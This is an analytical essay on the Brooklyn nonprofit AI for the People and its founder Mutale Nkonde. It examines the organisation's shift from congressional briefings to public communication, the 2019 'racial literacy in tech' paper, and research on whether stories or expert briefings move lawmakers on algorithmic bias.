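# AI for the People: racial literacy and public communication as a way to change AI

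## What AI for the People is and why it turned to communication

AI for the People is a small nonprofit in Brooklyn, New York, that works on race and artificial intelligence. Mutale Nkonde, a former broadcast journalist who had been advising a member of Congress on technology, founded it in 2019. For most of its history it has worked through film, news coverage, social media and celebrity, and much less through lobbying or technical research. Nkonde believes AI continues to harm Black people partly because the public and lawmakers assume technology is neutral, so nobody demands that it change.

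A theory of change is an organisation's account of how its activities should lead to the result it wants. In AI for the People's theory, roughly, the organisation finds a harm and tells a story about it. Black communities, the wider public and lawmakers come across the story and stop thinking of technology as neutral. They then support rules for automated systems, and companies change how they build technology because the law and their customers require it. Any of these steps can fail even if the others succeed. For example, a film could reach millions of people without changing any votes in Congress.

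The harm in these stories is usually algorithmic bias, where an automated system systematically treats a group worse or differently. Nkonde gave the example of racial bias in Facebook's handling of housing in an interview recorded at the end of 2020 for Untying Knots' *Uprooting Digital Oppression*, a Harvard Kennedy School podcast. Suppose an advertising system learns from past clicks to show homes for sale mainly to white users, even though nobody at the company wrote a rule about race. A Black family looking for a house would never see the advertisement and would have no way of knowing they had missed it.

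### From journalism to Congress

Most public information about Nkonde's career comes from interviews and from short profiles on university, foundation and conference websites, nearly all titled *Mutale Nkonde*. People usually supply such profiles themselves, so the profiles are good evidence of how Nkonde has presented the work but weaker evidence of what it achieved.

Nkonde began at the BBC, making long documentaries about contemporary Black British culture, according to the Notre Dame Institute for Advanced Study. The Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's institute for the study of the internet, says Nkonde also worked on documentaries for CNN and ABC. Nkonde moved into technology in 2013, becoming a community advocate for coding and dealing with Google's external relations team, according to the London Speaker Bureau.

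In 2018 Data & Society, a New York research institute that studies the social effects of technology, gave Nkonde a one-year fellowship. During the fellowship she co-wrote the 2019 paper on racial literacy and, according to her Data & Society profile, *Mutale Nkonde*, founded the Dorothy Vaughan Tech Symposium, a series of briefings on Capitol Hill. She was also advising Yvette Clarke, a Democrat who represents part of Brooklyn in the House, though sources differ on when this began. Data & Society gave 2016 when announcing a talk by Nkonde, while Critical Race Digital Studies, an academic network, dates her work in Congress from 2017.

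Nkonde told Untying Knots that she lived in New York during this period and spent three days a week in Washington, talking to members of the Congressional Black Caucus and supporting Clarke's office. By her count, the work led to 25 briefings over about 18 months. The first, titled "What is an algorithm?", filled its room, though Nkonde was not sure the audience had understood. The agenda came from complaints by Clarke's constituents. Two tenant activists in Brooklyn, for instance, objected to a plan to replace their building's key fobs with facial recognition. In 2019 Clarke's office introduced bills on automated decision systems, on deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people) and on facial recognition in housing.

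### Why a policy shop became a communications firm

At the start of 2020, Nkonde still expected AI for the People to be a "policy shop", an organisation that develops and argues for legislation, but the plan changed that year. Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy and civil society, where Nkonde held another fellowship, attributes the change to the circumstances of the time. The pandemic had pushed daily life online, the movement for Black lives had the attention of the press and of foundations, and Nkonde saw that a background in television might now be as useful as one in policy. The Berkman Klein Center's list of her media appearances supports this account, with no items for March or April 2020 and seven for June, more than for any other month. Several of the June items are about police use of facial recognition.

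Nkonde herself traces the reason further back, to the briefings. She told Untying Knots that people repeatedly would not believe that "these technologies have the ability to make racist determinations". They treated her as an angry Black woman with a grudge against the industry. It helped to show them papers by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist then at Google, because criticism from a Google employee was harder to dismiss. But Nkonde thought the general problem was that nobody was communicating any of this, and as a journalist by training she set up a firm to do it.

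The whole strategy depends on this story, which is plausible but supported only by one person's recollection, given while she was looking for funders for a communications firm. Data & Society had announced that Nkonde would spend the following year at Harvard on an ethnographic study of how congressional staffers learn about AI policy. That study could have tested the claim directly, but if she published any findings, they are hard to find.

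Nkonde has also described the trouble in Congress in other ways. In the Data & Society talk, the complaint was that Congress felt no urgency about racial bias in machine learning. A staffer can accept that a system discriminates and still treat it as a low priority. The audience at the first briefing may not have known what an algorithm was. Overcoming indifference takes pressure from voters, while people who don't know the basics need teaching. A moving film about a biased system most directly addresses disbelief. It may also help with indifference and ignorance, but that needs its own argument. The example of Gebru's papers is awkward too, because Nkonde got a hearing there through technical evidence from a credible insider, not through a story.

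Besides the disbelief, Nkonde had two more practical reasons for turning to communication. According to her London Speaker Bureau profile, she found the legislation hard to advance and looked for new ways to influence AI policy. The work also paid badly. Nkonde told Untying Knots that every fellowship paid less than $25,000 a year and none came with health insurance, and she was supporting two children. To earn a proper living from the work, she needed a legal entity that could take in money. These reasons do not count against the strategy, but they mean that she did not choose communication purely because of what she had concluded about changing laws.

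### Who campaigned for the 2019 bills

The best-known part of the organisation's history is the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would have required companies to study the effects of their automated systems. Sources disagree about whether AI for the People played any part in it.

Stanford PACS, the Berkman Klein Center and the Council on Foundations, an association of American grantmakers, all date the work on the bill to before the organisation was founded and describe Nkonde as one member of a team. Other accounts credit the organisation. The Oxford Internet Institute states on its website that AI for the People "launched by leading the advocacy" for the bill. HOPE Global Forums, a conference on economic opportunity, makes the same claim. The VII Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence and the Threat to the Real*, an interview for photojournalists, describes AI for the People as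 campaigning for the bill in 2019. Salzburg Global, which runs international seminars, instead describes Nkonde as the bill's "lead advocate" while a fellow at Data & Society.

The dates support the accounts that put the bill first. Clarke introduced it in April 2019, during the Data & Society fellowship. Nkonde told Untying Knots that AI for the People took shape during the Harvard fellowship, in the 2019–20 academic year, and called the organisation an homage to the bills. The later versions seem to fold the founder's earlier work into the organisation's history, as often happens.

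The bills came out of briefings, constituents' complaints and work inside a congressional office. AI for the People did not campaign for them, so they are not evidence that its methods can put legislation before Congress. Nkonde then stopped making this kind of ordinary policy work her main focus. Stanford PACS sums up the organisation's creed as communication coming before policy and informing it, but Nkonde herself did policy work first and then turned to communication.

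### Money and size

The MacArthur Foundation's grants page, *AI for the People*, lists three awards. The first, $20,000 in 2020, paid for a five-month survey of organisations working on race, technology and social justice. The foundation then gave $200,000 in 2021 and $350,000 in 2023, each over two years for general operating costs. The foundation dates the organisation's founding to 2019. The tax authorities granted it charitable status in March 2020, which is probably why Critical Race Digital Studies gives that month as the start.

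Grantable's *Ai for the People Inc*, a compilation of funders' tax filings, lists 19 grants from nine funders between 2020 and 2024, totaling $2.43 million. MacArthur is the largest known funder but supplied less than a quarter of that total.

| Year | Grants recorded | Largest single grant |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $90,000 | Lenfest Institute for Journalism, $50,000 |
| 2021 | $425,000 | MacArthur Foundation, $200,000 |
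| 2022 | $465,000 | Craig Newmark Foundation, $250,000 |
| 2023 | $775,000 | Craig Newmark Foundation, $200,000 |
| 2024 | $675,000 | Surdna Foundation, $250,000 |

Figures for the organisation's own finances are available for only one year, 2022, when it had revenue of $934,125 and assets of $289,411, according to 501c3Lookup's *AI FOR THE PEOPLE INC*, which republishes data from the tax authorities. The revenue was about twice the grants on record for that year. Consulting fees, gifts from individuals or a multi-year grant recorded in full that year could each explain the gap.

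These records do not include spending or staff numbers. Charity Navigator, which rates American charities, gives the organisation no marks for making its tax form available on its website. More than three-quarters of the grant money was general support, not tied to any project, so outsiders cannot work out what a given film or campaign cost, or judge whether it was better value than, say, another 25 briefings. The figures do show that the organisation was small relative to its aim of changing what a country believes about technology. It took in under a million dollars in the one year for which its revenue is public.

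### From popular culture to advice

The organisation has changed its description of itself several times. An early version, preserved on the Berkman Klein Center's website, described the mission as ending the under-representation of Black professionals in American technology by 2030. It listed recruiting and developing technologists first among the methods, ahead of commissioning research and working with journalists, film makers and artists to change the story that technology is neutral. The other descriptions omit the hiring goal, which was the only goal with a date and a number, and so the only one an outsider could have used to judge whether the organisation had succeeded.

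Descriptions of AI for the People from 2020 to 2023 centre on culture. MacArthur's 2020 entry describes a nonprofit that uses popular culture to educate Black audiences. In 2021 the organisation is described as a "communications firm" that turns its own research into media campaigns, and in 2023 as a "public interest communications firm". The Nathan Cummings Foundation, which named Nkonde a finalist in 2021, calls the method entertainment education, which uses film, television, music or celebrity to teach an audience or change its behaviour. The foundation lists government surveillance of Black people and online disinformation as the two areas of work. AI for the People's work in these years included a film made with Amnesty International for a campaign to ban facial recognition, and a 2020 social media campaign aimed at Black voters.

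Later profiles describe AI for the People differently. A HOPE Global Forums profile, written after Nkonde joined the Oxford Internet Institute in October 2023, calls it a "public sector Responsible AI Team" working on product policy, the rules that govern what a technology product may do. Critical Race Digital Studies uses the same phrase. Worth, a business magazine, says the organisation advises both a United Nations project on business and technology and investors in venture capital funds. Salzburg Global's profile describes a "global nonprofit" that advises "major decision makers", including the Biden White House, and does not mention film or music.

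AI for the People planned part of this shift early on. Nkonde told Untying Knots in 2020 that the organisation was looking at paid consulting because a time might come when Black lives did not matter to funders. Advising a government or a fund is a different theory of change from persuading the public, since an adviser needs access to a few people with power and can do without a change in general belief. These profiles suggest that AI for the People moved from persuading the public to advising, but if it did, it has not published an assessment of what its years of communication work accomplished or why it moved on.

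### In 2025 and 2026

Little can be found about the organisation's current work. Salzburg Global last updated its profile in February 2026, but the text is older, since it describes a June 2025 meeting with UNESCO in Paris as upcoming. The only new activity in it is shareholder activism, which means using the votes that come with owning a company's shares to press for changes in its conduct. According to the profile, AI for the People took this up in 2025, and "one of the earliest victories" was a vote for Microsoft to study misinformation in its generative AI.

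The claim is overstated. A proposal of this kind received 21% support when Microsoft's shareholders voted on it in December 2023 (Fortune, 2024). Open MIC and two other campaigning groups, Arjuna Capital and Ekō, filed it again for the December 2024 meeting. Both votes came before the year in which AI for the People is supposed to have started, and other organisations ran the campaign. Voting for a proposal is not a victory unless the proposal passes or the company gives way, and the profile mentions neither. According to the profile, the organisation also voted to protect diversity programmes at Apple.

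Nkonde is easier to trace. She has sat on TikTok's content advisory council since 2020 and is now a doctoral student at Cambridge. She holds a scholarship from the Harding Distinguished Postgraduate Scholars Programme. According to her profile there, she studies how toxic, Christian-inspired ideologies online affect the political attitudes of African American men. The programme's notice about her television interview on AI and human bias, *Mutale Nkonde appears on Al Jazeera's The Listening Post* (11 June 2026), introduces her as a Cambridge student and a Harding scholar and does not mention AI for the People.

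## Racial literacy: what the 2019 paper proposed and how well it is supported

While she was briefing Congress, Nkonde was also trying to persuade technology companies. In May 2019, Jessie Daniels, Nkonde and Darakhshan Mir argued in *Advancing Racial Literacy in Tech* that people who build technology should learn about race as part of their job. Daniels is a sociologist at Hunter College in New York who studies racism online, and Mir is a computer scientist at Bucknell University who works on data privacy. Their paper is about nine pages long and is closer to a manifesto than to research.

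The 2019 paper defines racial literacy as a learnable skill that combines an understanding of structural racism, emotional intelligence about race, and a commitment to act. Structural racism is racial disadvantage that laws, institutions and routine practices produce, whether or not anyone intends it.

### Where the term comes from

The term "racial literacy" was already about fifteen years old. Lani Guinier, a law professor at Harvard, used it in a 2004 essay on *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court ruling against segregated schools. Guinier thought American liberals had treated racism as personal prejudice and had missed how race helps keep money and power where they are. She used the term to mean learning to see this effect of race. In the same year, the sociologist France Winddance Twine applied it to white parents in Britain who were teaching their children of African descent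 to recognise and deal with racism.

Howard Stevenson, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, gave the term a more clinical meaning in 2014. He uses it to mean the ability to handle a racially stressful encounter with cognitive behavioural techniques, according to *Racial Literacy in Tech*, a web page from CS4All, New York City's computer science programme for schools. A person first "reads" the encounter by noticing that race is a factor, then "recasts" it by examining their own stress and planning how to manage it, and "resolves" it by choosing whether to engage and preparing a response.

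Daniels and colleagues cite Twine and Stevenson but not Guinier, although their stress on systems over personal prejudice is very close to Guinier's.

### What the paper asks people to learn

The paper's version of racial literacy has three foundations:

- an intellectual understanding of how structural racism works in algorithms, on social media platforms and in technologies that nobody has built yet;
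- the emotional intelligence to resolve racially stressful situations inside an organisation;
- a commitment to act to reduce harm to communities of colour.

Suppose a team is about to release a face recognition system. An engineer with the right understanding would ask whose faces the team used to train it. If the question made the meeting tense, emotional intelligence would help people keep discussing it. If the answer was bad, the commitment to act would lead them to delay the release.

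The intellectual part consists of six ideas, which Daniels and colleagues credit to Twine:

- racism is a problem of the present, not just of history;
- race intersects with class, gender and sexuality;
- people learn racial identities through social practices;
- people need a vocabulary for discussing race, racism and antiracism;
- people need to interpret racial codes and practices accurately;
- whiteness has a symbolic value in society.

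None of these six is about computers, and the paper includes no technical instruction. An engineer could accept all of them and still not know how to check a dataset for bias.

For emotional intelligence, there are five stages:

- **Denial:** the person sees no problem.
- **Absence:** they would rather stay out of discussions about race.
- **Confessional:** they are starting to understand racism and feel they have to tell everyone.
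- **Comfortable:** they can recognise structural racism.
- **Transformational:** they are committed to stopping the harm.

The stages come from an *Education Week* blog post by Jal Mehta, "The White Journey to Racial Awareness". They describe someone who starts out not noticing racism, so they would be of little use to a Black engineer in a hostile meeting. Stevenson's method is also meant for people who are under stress because they are targets of racism. Daniels and colleagues put both kinds of learning under one heading. The stages also overlap with the rest of the framework, because recognising structural racism is already part of the intellectual understanding and the transformational stage is a commitment to act. This overlap would make emotional intelligence hard to measure separately.

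### Why hiring and bias training were not enough

Daniels and colleagues think the main obstacle is a belief that race doesn't matter to technology. They quote Safiya Noble, who wrote *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), on people in the industry who insist that code is just maths and maths can't discriminate. Nkonde described the same attitude in remarks that the Berkman Klein Center republished in November 2019, saying that people "want to pretend that it doesn't matter and that everybody is the same". She remembered much the same disbelief from her briefings in Congress.

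Most of the paper's argument is about why companies' existing programmes dealing with race fell short. One approach was to improve the "pipeline", meaning the supply of job candidates from under-represented groups. Despite years of effort, Facebook's staff were 52% white, 38% Asian, 4% Latinx and 2% Black. Daniels and colleagues accept that diverse teams do better but complain that companies have not managed to hire them, which is as much a reason to hire better as to teach racial literacy. A company could sensibly do both, since it can teach racial literacy to its existing staff while changing whom it hires. Nkonde evidently hadn't given up on hiring, since an early description of AI for the People put it at the centre of the mission.

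People in the industry also told the three that talk of "diversity and inclusion" was often a way of avoiding race. Staff would speak of "background" or "experience" instead, and the few Black and Latinx employees ended up educating their colleagues and managers. Racial literacy differs mainly in naming racism directly. It also expects everyone to learn about racism, which might take some of the burden off Black staff. But a company can send its employees to a workshop on structural racism, as it can to one on inclusion, without changing any of its products.

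Daniels and colleagues most sharply criticize training in implicit bias, the associations about groups that people hold without being aware of them. Such training often uses the implicit association test, a computer exercise that measures how strongly someone links a group, such as Black people, with words like "good" or "bad". They write that this approach has not worked in two decades, and that the idea of brains "hard-wired" for bias leaves people without a way to improve.

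"Hard-wired" is unfair to the research, because psychologists who studied implicit bias were reporting that it could shift. Two pages earlier, Daniels and colleagues cite one such paper to support their hope that people can change. It was published in 2001, deals with "unlearning" automatic biases, and refers in its title to the "malleability of implicit prejudice". A better distinction is that implicit bias training tries to change associations in one person's head, while racial literacy is also about systems that can discriminate whatever the people running them think or feel.

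### Latanya Sweeney's study of adverts

The paper's main example of such a system is an advertising service. Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, investigated it after a search for her name brought up the advert "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?", although she had no arrest record.

For *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) started with 63 first names, nearly all from earlier research on names that parents gave mostly to Black or mostly to white babies. She found 2,184 full names of real people with those first names. In autumn 2012 she searched for each full name on Google and on the Reuters news site, where Google also supplied the adverts. Instant Checkmate, which sells background reports on people, was the only advertiser that used the word "arrest" in its adverts.

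Daniels and colleagues report that searches for Black-associated names brought up adverts suggesting an arrest 81–86% of the time on Reuters and 92–95% of the time on Google. They say this was not true of white-associated names but give no figures for them. In Sweeney's study, those percentages cover only three names, DeShawn, Darnell and Jermaine, which had the highest rates on Reuters. The table compares these names with the three white-associated names Sweeney chose (Geoffrey, Jill and Emma) and with all the names in the study.

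| Measure | Black-associated names | White-associated names |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Instant Checkmate adverts suggesting an arrest: Reuters, three names | 81–86% | 23–29% |
| The same: Google, three names | 92–95% | 0–60% |
| The same: Reuters, all names | 60% (291 of 488) | 48% (308 of 638) |
| The same: Google, all names | 92% (335 of 366) | 80% (53 of 66) |
| Arrest adverts per 100 names searched: Reuters | 35 | 23 |
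| Arrest adverts per 100 names searched: Google | 40 | 4 |

Across all the names, the gap in the share of adverts was 12 percentage points on each site, far smaller than in the three-name figures but still unlikely to be due to chance. Some names did not fit the pattern. On Reuters, Dustin, a white-associated name, drew arrest adverts 81% of the time, while Latanya drew them 42% of the time, below the average for white-associated names.

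The last two rows of the table divide Sweeney's advert counts by the number of names in the sample, 835 Black-associated and 1,349 white-associated. They matter because the percentages are shares of one company's adverts, not of searches, and on Google white-associated names seldom brought up an Instant Checkmate advert. Emma's 0% comes from 60 searches that brought up none. Per name, the gap on Google was about tenfold, though some of it may come from the sample, since the white-associated names tended to belong to people with a larger presence online. Even so, Daniels and colleagues chose figures that exaggerate one difference and overlooked another that may have been more serious.

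They also went further than Sweeney on the cause, writing that there was "simply, a racial bias in the algorithm". Sweeney left the question open. Instant Checkmate might have written more arrest adverts for Black-associated names, although its representatives told Sweeney that they had given Google the same text for groups of last names. If the company did supply the same choice of adverts for everyone, Google's system could have learned that people clicked on "Arrested?" more often when a name sounded Black, because it showed the wording that got the most clicks. Sweeney also wondered whether the way Google stored adverts for fast delivery had skewed the results.

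Whether racial literacy could have helped depends on which explanation is right. If the advertiser was targeting Black-associated names, training Google's engineers would not have changed what the advertiser wrote. If the system was learning from clicks, an engineer who understood race might have thought to compare the results for different groups before launch. But if a rule had required that comparison, engineers with no racial literacy would also have caught the problem. Sweeney herself suggested a technical solution, in which advertising software could take account of an advert's social and legal effects before showing it.

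### The evidence from medicine

Daniels and colleagues write that racial literacy has "already proven effective" in medicine and that researchers working with medical schools "have seen real change", but the three works they cite do not show this.

The source for the "real change" is Stevenson's 2014 book, *Promoting Racial Literacy in Schools*. As the title indicates, the book is about schools, so it is an odd source for results from medicine. In *Understanding Race in Doctoral Student Socialization*, Felder, Stevenson and Gasman analysed how race had affected 11 African Americans' relationships with faculty and progress towards their doctorates in education, which all 11 had completed. The study is useful for understanding doctoral study, but it did not test training or involve doctors or nurses.

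The remaining example is a project at the University of Washington's nursing school, which Carole Schroeder and Robin DiAngelo described in 2010. According to Wolf (2021), in *Racism and Nursing*, faculty and staff attended workshops on "Un-Doing Racism" and then a formal course on white privilege. The school planned a diversity committee and a course on oppression in healthcare, and the dean publicly apologised for its institutional discrimination. Wolf sums up the outcome as "positive changes for participants". But Daniels and colleagues claim that such work better equips schools to train doctors and nurses who do less harm to patients, and a change in a nursing school's faculty is still several steps from that outcome.

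Other nursing scholars have been less optimistic. In *Rejecting the myth of equal opportunity*, Iheduru-Anderson and Wahi (2021) reviewed research on racism in the profession and wrote that efforts to address it in nursing leadership and education had met with "little success".

### Whether training changes what people do

Studies of related training in nursing suggest that it is easier to change what people think than what they do. In 2016 Beard gave nurse educators a single session on multicultural teaching. A week later their awareness and attitudes had improved but their practice had not, though they had had little time to change their courses. In 2019 O'Connor and colleagues tested a three-day training on diversity, equity and inclusion. Nurse educators felt more capable on 13 of 17 measures, but the researchers asked them as soon as the training ended, so the study cannot show whether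 they went on to teach differently.

Training can also leave people's view of themselves largely unchanged. Hantke, St. Denis and Graham (2022), in *Racism and antiracism in nursing education*, examined how white nursing faculty talked after an introduction to antiracism. The faculty often presented themselves as innocent or benevolent. Of the five stages, this sounds closer to confessional than to transformational.

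A much larger trial appears in *Recommendation 1.0 Evidence Profile*, a summary of evidence on anti-Black racism from the Registered Nurses' Association of Ontario (RNAO). Researchers randomly assigned whole groups of staff either to be offered a workshop (4,424 people) or to serve as a comparison (4,233 people). The workshop had no overall effect on whether people felt safe, heard and fairly treated at work. Of seven questions about this, only the one on respectful meetings showed an improvement, and it was tiny. Only about a third of the people in the workshop groups attended, so the trial could have missed a benefit to those who did. It does suggest that offering a voluntary workshop will do little for a workplace as a whole.

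Research on implicit bias has a similar problem. In 2019 Patrick Forscher and colleagues pooled 492 studies of ways to change people's scores on implicit tests. Scores could change, usually slightly, but the changes did not reliably carry over into behaviour. Daniels and colleagues therefore had good reason to doubt implicit bias training, but that does not make racial literacy a better alternative. Showing that would take a trial comparing the two approaches' effects on products, and Daniels and colleagues cite none. Such a trial could, for example, measure a system's error rates for different racial groups before and after its developers had the training.

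### What came of the paper

Daniels and colleagues listed six next steps: a series of online videos, a tool for assessing racial literacy, a curriculum for computer science classes, further research, pilot workshops and a meeting in late 2019. It is unclear how many they delivered. Data & Society published a talk in which Daniels warned of a "high-tech Jim Crow", a reference to the laws that once enforced segregation in the American South. However, the talk was part of a series about the institute's fellows and was not billed as one of the promised videos. The assessment tool was probably the most important of the six, because without one a company cannot tell whether its staff have learned anything.

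The idea caught on in education. New York City's CS4All adopted the three foundations almost word for word and paired them with Stevenson's method, which it uses to help teachers handle racially stressful moments in computer science classrooms. Lloyd Talley, a developmental psychologist who worked with the city's teachers, developed the framework further. In *Getting Started with Digital Racial Literacy in Computer Science Education*, he defines digital racial literacy as awareness of bias in technology, the ability to handle the emotions the subject brings up, and the ability to act against inequity.

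The chapter is a practical guide for teachers. In one example, a teacher shows ten- and eleven-year-olds a video of an automatic soap dispenser that responds to a white hand, and even to a white paper towel, but not to a Black hand. The children try to work out why. Talley also prepares students for racism they may face at work or in the products they use, so the emotional part depends less on the learner starting in denial. Access to courses and careers is one of four areas Talley wants teachers to cover, so the chapter also returns to the supply of talent.

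Talley found the work difficult. Many of the teachers had misconceptions about race and about how discrimination shows up in technology, and teachers often reacted to the subject with avoidance, fear or anger. These teachers had joined a programme about equity, so a compulsory session for engineers at a technology company might well go worse.

When Data & Society announced the paper, it described the proposal as an appeal to technology companies. The emotional part in particular assumes a workplace where colleagues have to get through difficult conversations together. AI for the People has mostly spoken to Black communities, the wider public and lawmakers instead. Someone watching a film at home can learn how an algorithm comes to discriminate and may want to act, but can't inspect the training data or delay a product's release. They can vote, complain or stop using the product, but the technology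 will change only if a legislator or a company responds.

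## How stories are supposed to change law and industry

AI for the People mostly speaks to people who cannot fix a biased system themselves, so its strategy has to explain how a viewer's change of mind leads to a new law or a better product. Nkonde described the steps to Untying Knots at the end of 2020. They come down to four premises:

- Lawmakers and the public fail to act on racial bias in AI because they think technology is neutral.
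- Popular culture changes that belief better than briefings do.
- Once people believe differently, lawmakers act.
- Companies change when the law and the public both press them to.

### What the organisation made, and for whom

AI for the People names three audiences on Idealist, a website for charity jobs and volunteering. It uses television, journalism and film to persuade the general public that technology is not neutral. It teaches policymakers about civil rights, and it teaches Black communities how technology affects them in particular.

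When speaking to the public, Nkonde often tells the story of a single person. *Mutale Nknonde On How Biased Tech Design and Racial Disparity Intersect* (2021), the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's notes to a podcast interview, describes how police arrested Nijeer Parks, a New Jersey man, after a facial recognition system misidentified him. Parks could prove he had been 30 miles away, but he spent ten days in jail because he could not afford bail. His story shows, as an error rate would not, how a software mistake becomes worse for someone who is poor.

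A toolkit on facial recognition, "A Guide for Black and Other Advocates of Color", was meant for Black communities. Nkonde took it on as a project for a 2020–21 fellowship at the Notre Dame Institute for Advanced Study, but no published copy is easy to find. The material for policymakers was more conventional and included Nkonde's *Automated Anti-Blackness* (2020), a paper on facial recognition in Brooklyn. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, Nkonde also testified to a House committee in 2022 in support of the Algorithmic Accountability Act.

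Nkonde has explained the technology in interviews, with mixed accuracy. The best part of a long interview she gave in May 2020 to With a Side of Knowledge, a University of Notre Dame podcast, is about how a postcode can stand in for race. American lenders and officials once steered investment away from Black neighbourhoods, a practice called redlining, and many of those neighbourhoods are still poor and heavily policed. A program that uses postcodes to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend can therefore give a Black prisoner a worse score than a white prisoner with the same record, even if it has no data on race. Nkonde also described how the error reinforces itself when software trained on arrests sends police back to the same streets, where they make more arrests.

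But she also told listeners that "there is no testing in deep learning", which is wrong. Deep learning is machine learning that passes data through many layers of simple calculations, and developers routinely test such systems on examples they held back from training. Outsiders can test finished products too. *Face Mis-ID* (Raz, Bintz and colleagues, 2021) cites a well-known test of three commercial systems by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found an error rate of 34.7% on the faces of darker-skinned women. The mistake undercuts Nkonde's own policy, because the Algorithmic Accountability Act would require companies to test their systems.

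Nkonde also made smaller errors. She dated ProPublica's investigation of a risk-scoring program in Broward County, Florida, to 2017 and said that the program decided parole. ProPublica published the investigation in 2016, and it concerned scores that people received soon after arrest. These errors don't affect the main point about race, but they make it easier for sceptics to dismiss her, and she had already found some in Congress eager to do so.

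### Do people think technology is neutral?

Nkonde planned a Harvard study of congressional staffers that could have tested her recollection of disbelief. She told With a Side of Knowledge that she could not get the access she needed and switched to studying disinformation.

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) provides independent evidence from the same years. It covers 4.9 million public tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019 and 1,477 by members of Congress. About 28% of the congressional tweets raised ethical or social questions, compared with 5% of the public's. This category includes racial bias along with safety, privacy and human rights. Members of Congress who tweeted about AI were thus fairly willing to discuss its harms, at least in general terms. But Congress produced fewer than three AI tweets per seat over the three years, which looks more like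 inattention than disbelief.

Schiff cites research from 2023 in which the public was more sceptical than experts about the use of AI. People can distrust AI without knowing that it treats Black people worse, so there may still have been plenty to teach them. Given their scepticism, though, a campaign would probably do better to connect racial bias to worries they already have than to assume they trust the technology.

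### Stories against briefings

Part of the organisation's model came from *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 documentary about Al Gore's slide show on climate change. Nkonde told Untying Knots that AI for the People had contacted the people who made the slides and looked at the film as a case study. She concluded that it had raised public awareness but had not brought action. (A word in the recording is inaudible, so she may have meant a particular kind of action, such as legislation.)

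This is an odd model for an organisation that wants new laws. Nkonde may never have expected awareness to be enough. The Nathan Cummings Foundation wrote in 2021 that AI for the People also "builds power with Black communities" and supports them when they deal with policymakers. That work could supply what the film lacked, but the organisation has published little about how it does this or how many people it has helped.

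Entertainment education can get people to act, and a careful trial of a climate story measured the extent of this effect. In *The narrative of policy change*, Page, Ruebeck and Walsh (2023) recruited about 6,000 Americans who accepted that humans cause climate change but did not know that Congress had recently passed a major climate law. Some watched a factual video about the law, others watched the same video followed by a five-minute cartoon, and a control group saw neither. In the cartoon, a young woman whose dog dies in a heatwave helps to organise a march, and the government eventually passes a climate bill.

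The facts alone raised people's belief that the government responds to citizens by only 0.07 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The story added another 0.5. It also raised donations to climate lobbying groups by 19% and made people 54% more likely to look for information about nearby marches. The increase in belief persisted in a second survey a few days later, which participants did not know was connected to the first. The cartoon cost about $11,000 and featured no celebrities, so a group of AI for the People's size could afford to make something similar.

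However, the story had no detectable effect on whether people emailed Congress. Page and colleagues had also screened out anyone who doubted that humans cause climate change. A film about biased AI might work in the same way on viewers who already accept the problem and think protest is futile, but the trial gives no reason to expect it to convince sceptics.

Stories also engage lawmakers, though no more than expert information does. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes a late 2021 experiment that sent emails about AI to all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Some legislators received a story, such as that of Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Others received expert information with fact sheets, and a control group received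 only background on the organisation behind the emails. The full paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, reports that stories raised engagement by 34% over the control and expert information by 28%, a gap too small to show that either works better. Legislators of both parties engaged as much with emails about ethics as with those about economic competition.

The experiment counted clicking a link, or signing up for or attending a webinar, as engagement, so it does not show whether anyone changed a vote. Stories and information produced about equal engagement, which is encouraging for Nkonde because many people in AI policy had assumed that legislators needed technical expertise. But her case for giving up briefings requires stories to work better than information.

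Briefings also influenced legislators in the one setting where a researcher tested them directly. Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, worked for a caucus in a Southern state legislature and prepared briefings on 16 real bills. As he explained in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he met about 75 legislators and briefed each on four of the bills, picked at random. He then compared their support for those bills with their support for the rest. In *Legislating while Learning* (2018), he found that briefings made legislators more likely to support a bill, mostly when they already leaned towards it ideologically. The effect was larger when they also took cues from colleagues.

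The bills in Zelizer's experiments dealt with veterans, a far less divisive subject than race and policing, so briefings on biased AI might have had less effect. Still, Nkonde may have given up on briefings too soon. Her briefings had helped produce three bills in Congress, and repetition seemed to help in Zelizer's experiments. Briefings might have been most useful for turning sympathetic Democrats into co-sponsors, which is where the three bills were struggling.

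### From public opinion to Congress

Even if a film changes what the public believes, lawmakers may not notice. Schiff used the tweets to check whether changes in what the public posted predicted what members of Congress posted later. They did for AI in general and for its economic side, but not for its ethics.

This weakens the case for a strategy based on talking about racial bias, though Schiff warns that the method can only suggest cause and effect. The data also end in 2019, before the protests over George Floyd's murder and before chatbots made AI a common topic of conversation. People who tweeted about AI in those years were also not typical voters.

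State legislators respond to both constituents and national politicians, and especially to politically engaged partisans in their own state, according to CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), a summary of research at New York University. Page and colleagues also cite experiments below the national level in which messages from citizens, or information about constituents' opinions, changed legislators' votes. A film that leads a few hundred people in one district to contact their representative may therefore influence lawmakers more than one that leaves millions mildly concerned. But contacting Congress was the one kind of action that the climate cartoon did not increase.

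In her account of 2020, Nkonde gives most of the credit to protest. She told Spitfire Strategies' podcast *Keep Me Posted* that her team had struggled to find co-sponsors for the No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act and could not get it out of committee. A year later, after the Floyd protests, its ideas fed into the Justice in Policing Act, a much more prominent bill. "We owe so much to that movement," she said. The public pressure that reached Congress came from a mass movement, at a time when AI for the People had only just begun its communication work.

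### What became of the bills

The Algorithmic Accountability Act would require companies to conduct studies called impact assessments. Nkonde told With a Side of Knowledge that a company would have to test a system on groups such as Black people, women and people with disabilities before releasing it. If the system harmed them, the company would have to show how it would fix the problem and report to a federal agency. She compared this to the way the Food and Drug Administration oversees medicines. The 2019 bill was weaker than that comparison suggests, because it gave the job to the Federal Trade Commission, an existing consumer protection agency, and did not require companies to get approval before release.

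The No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act is narrower. It would ban facial recognition and similar technology, such as fingerprint scanning, from most federally subsidised housing.

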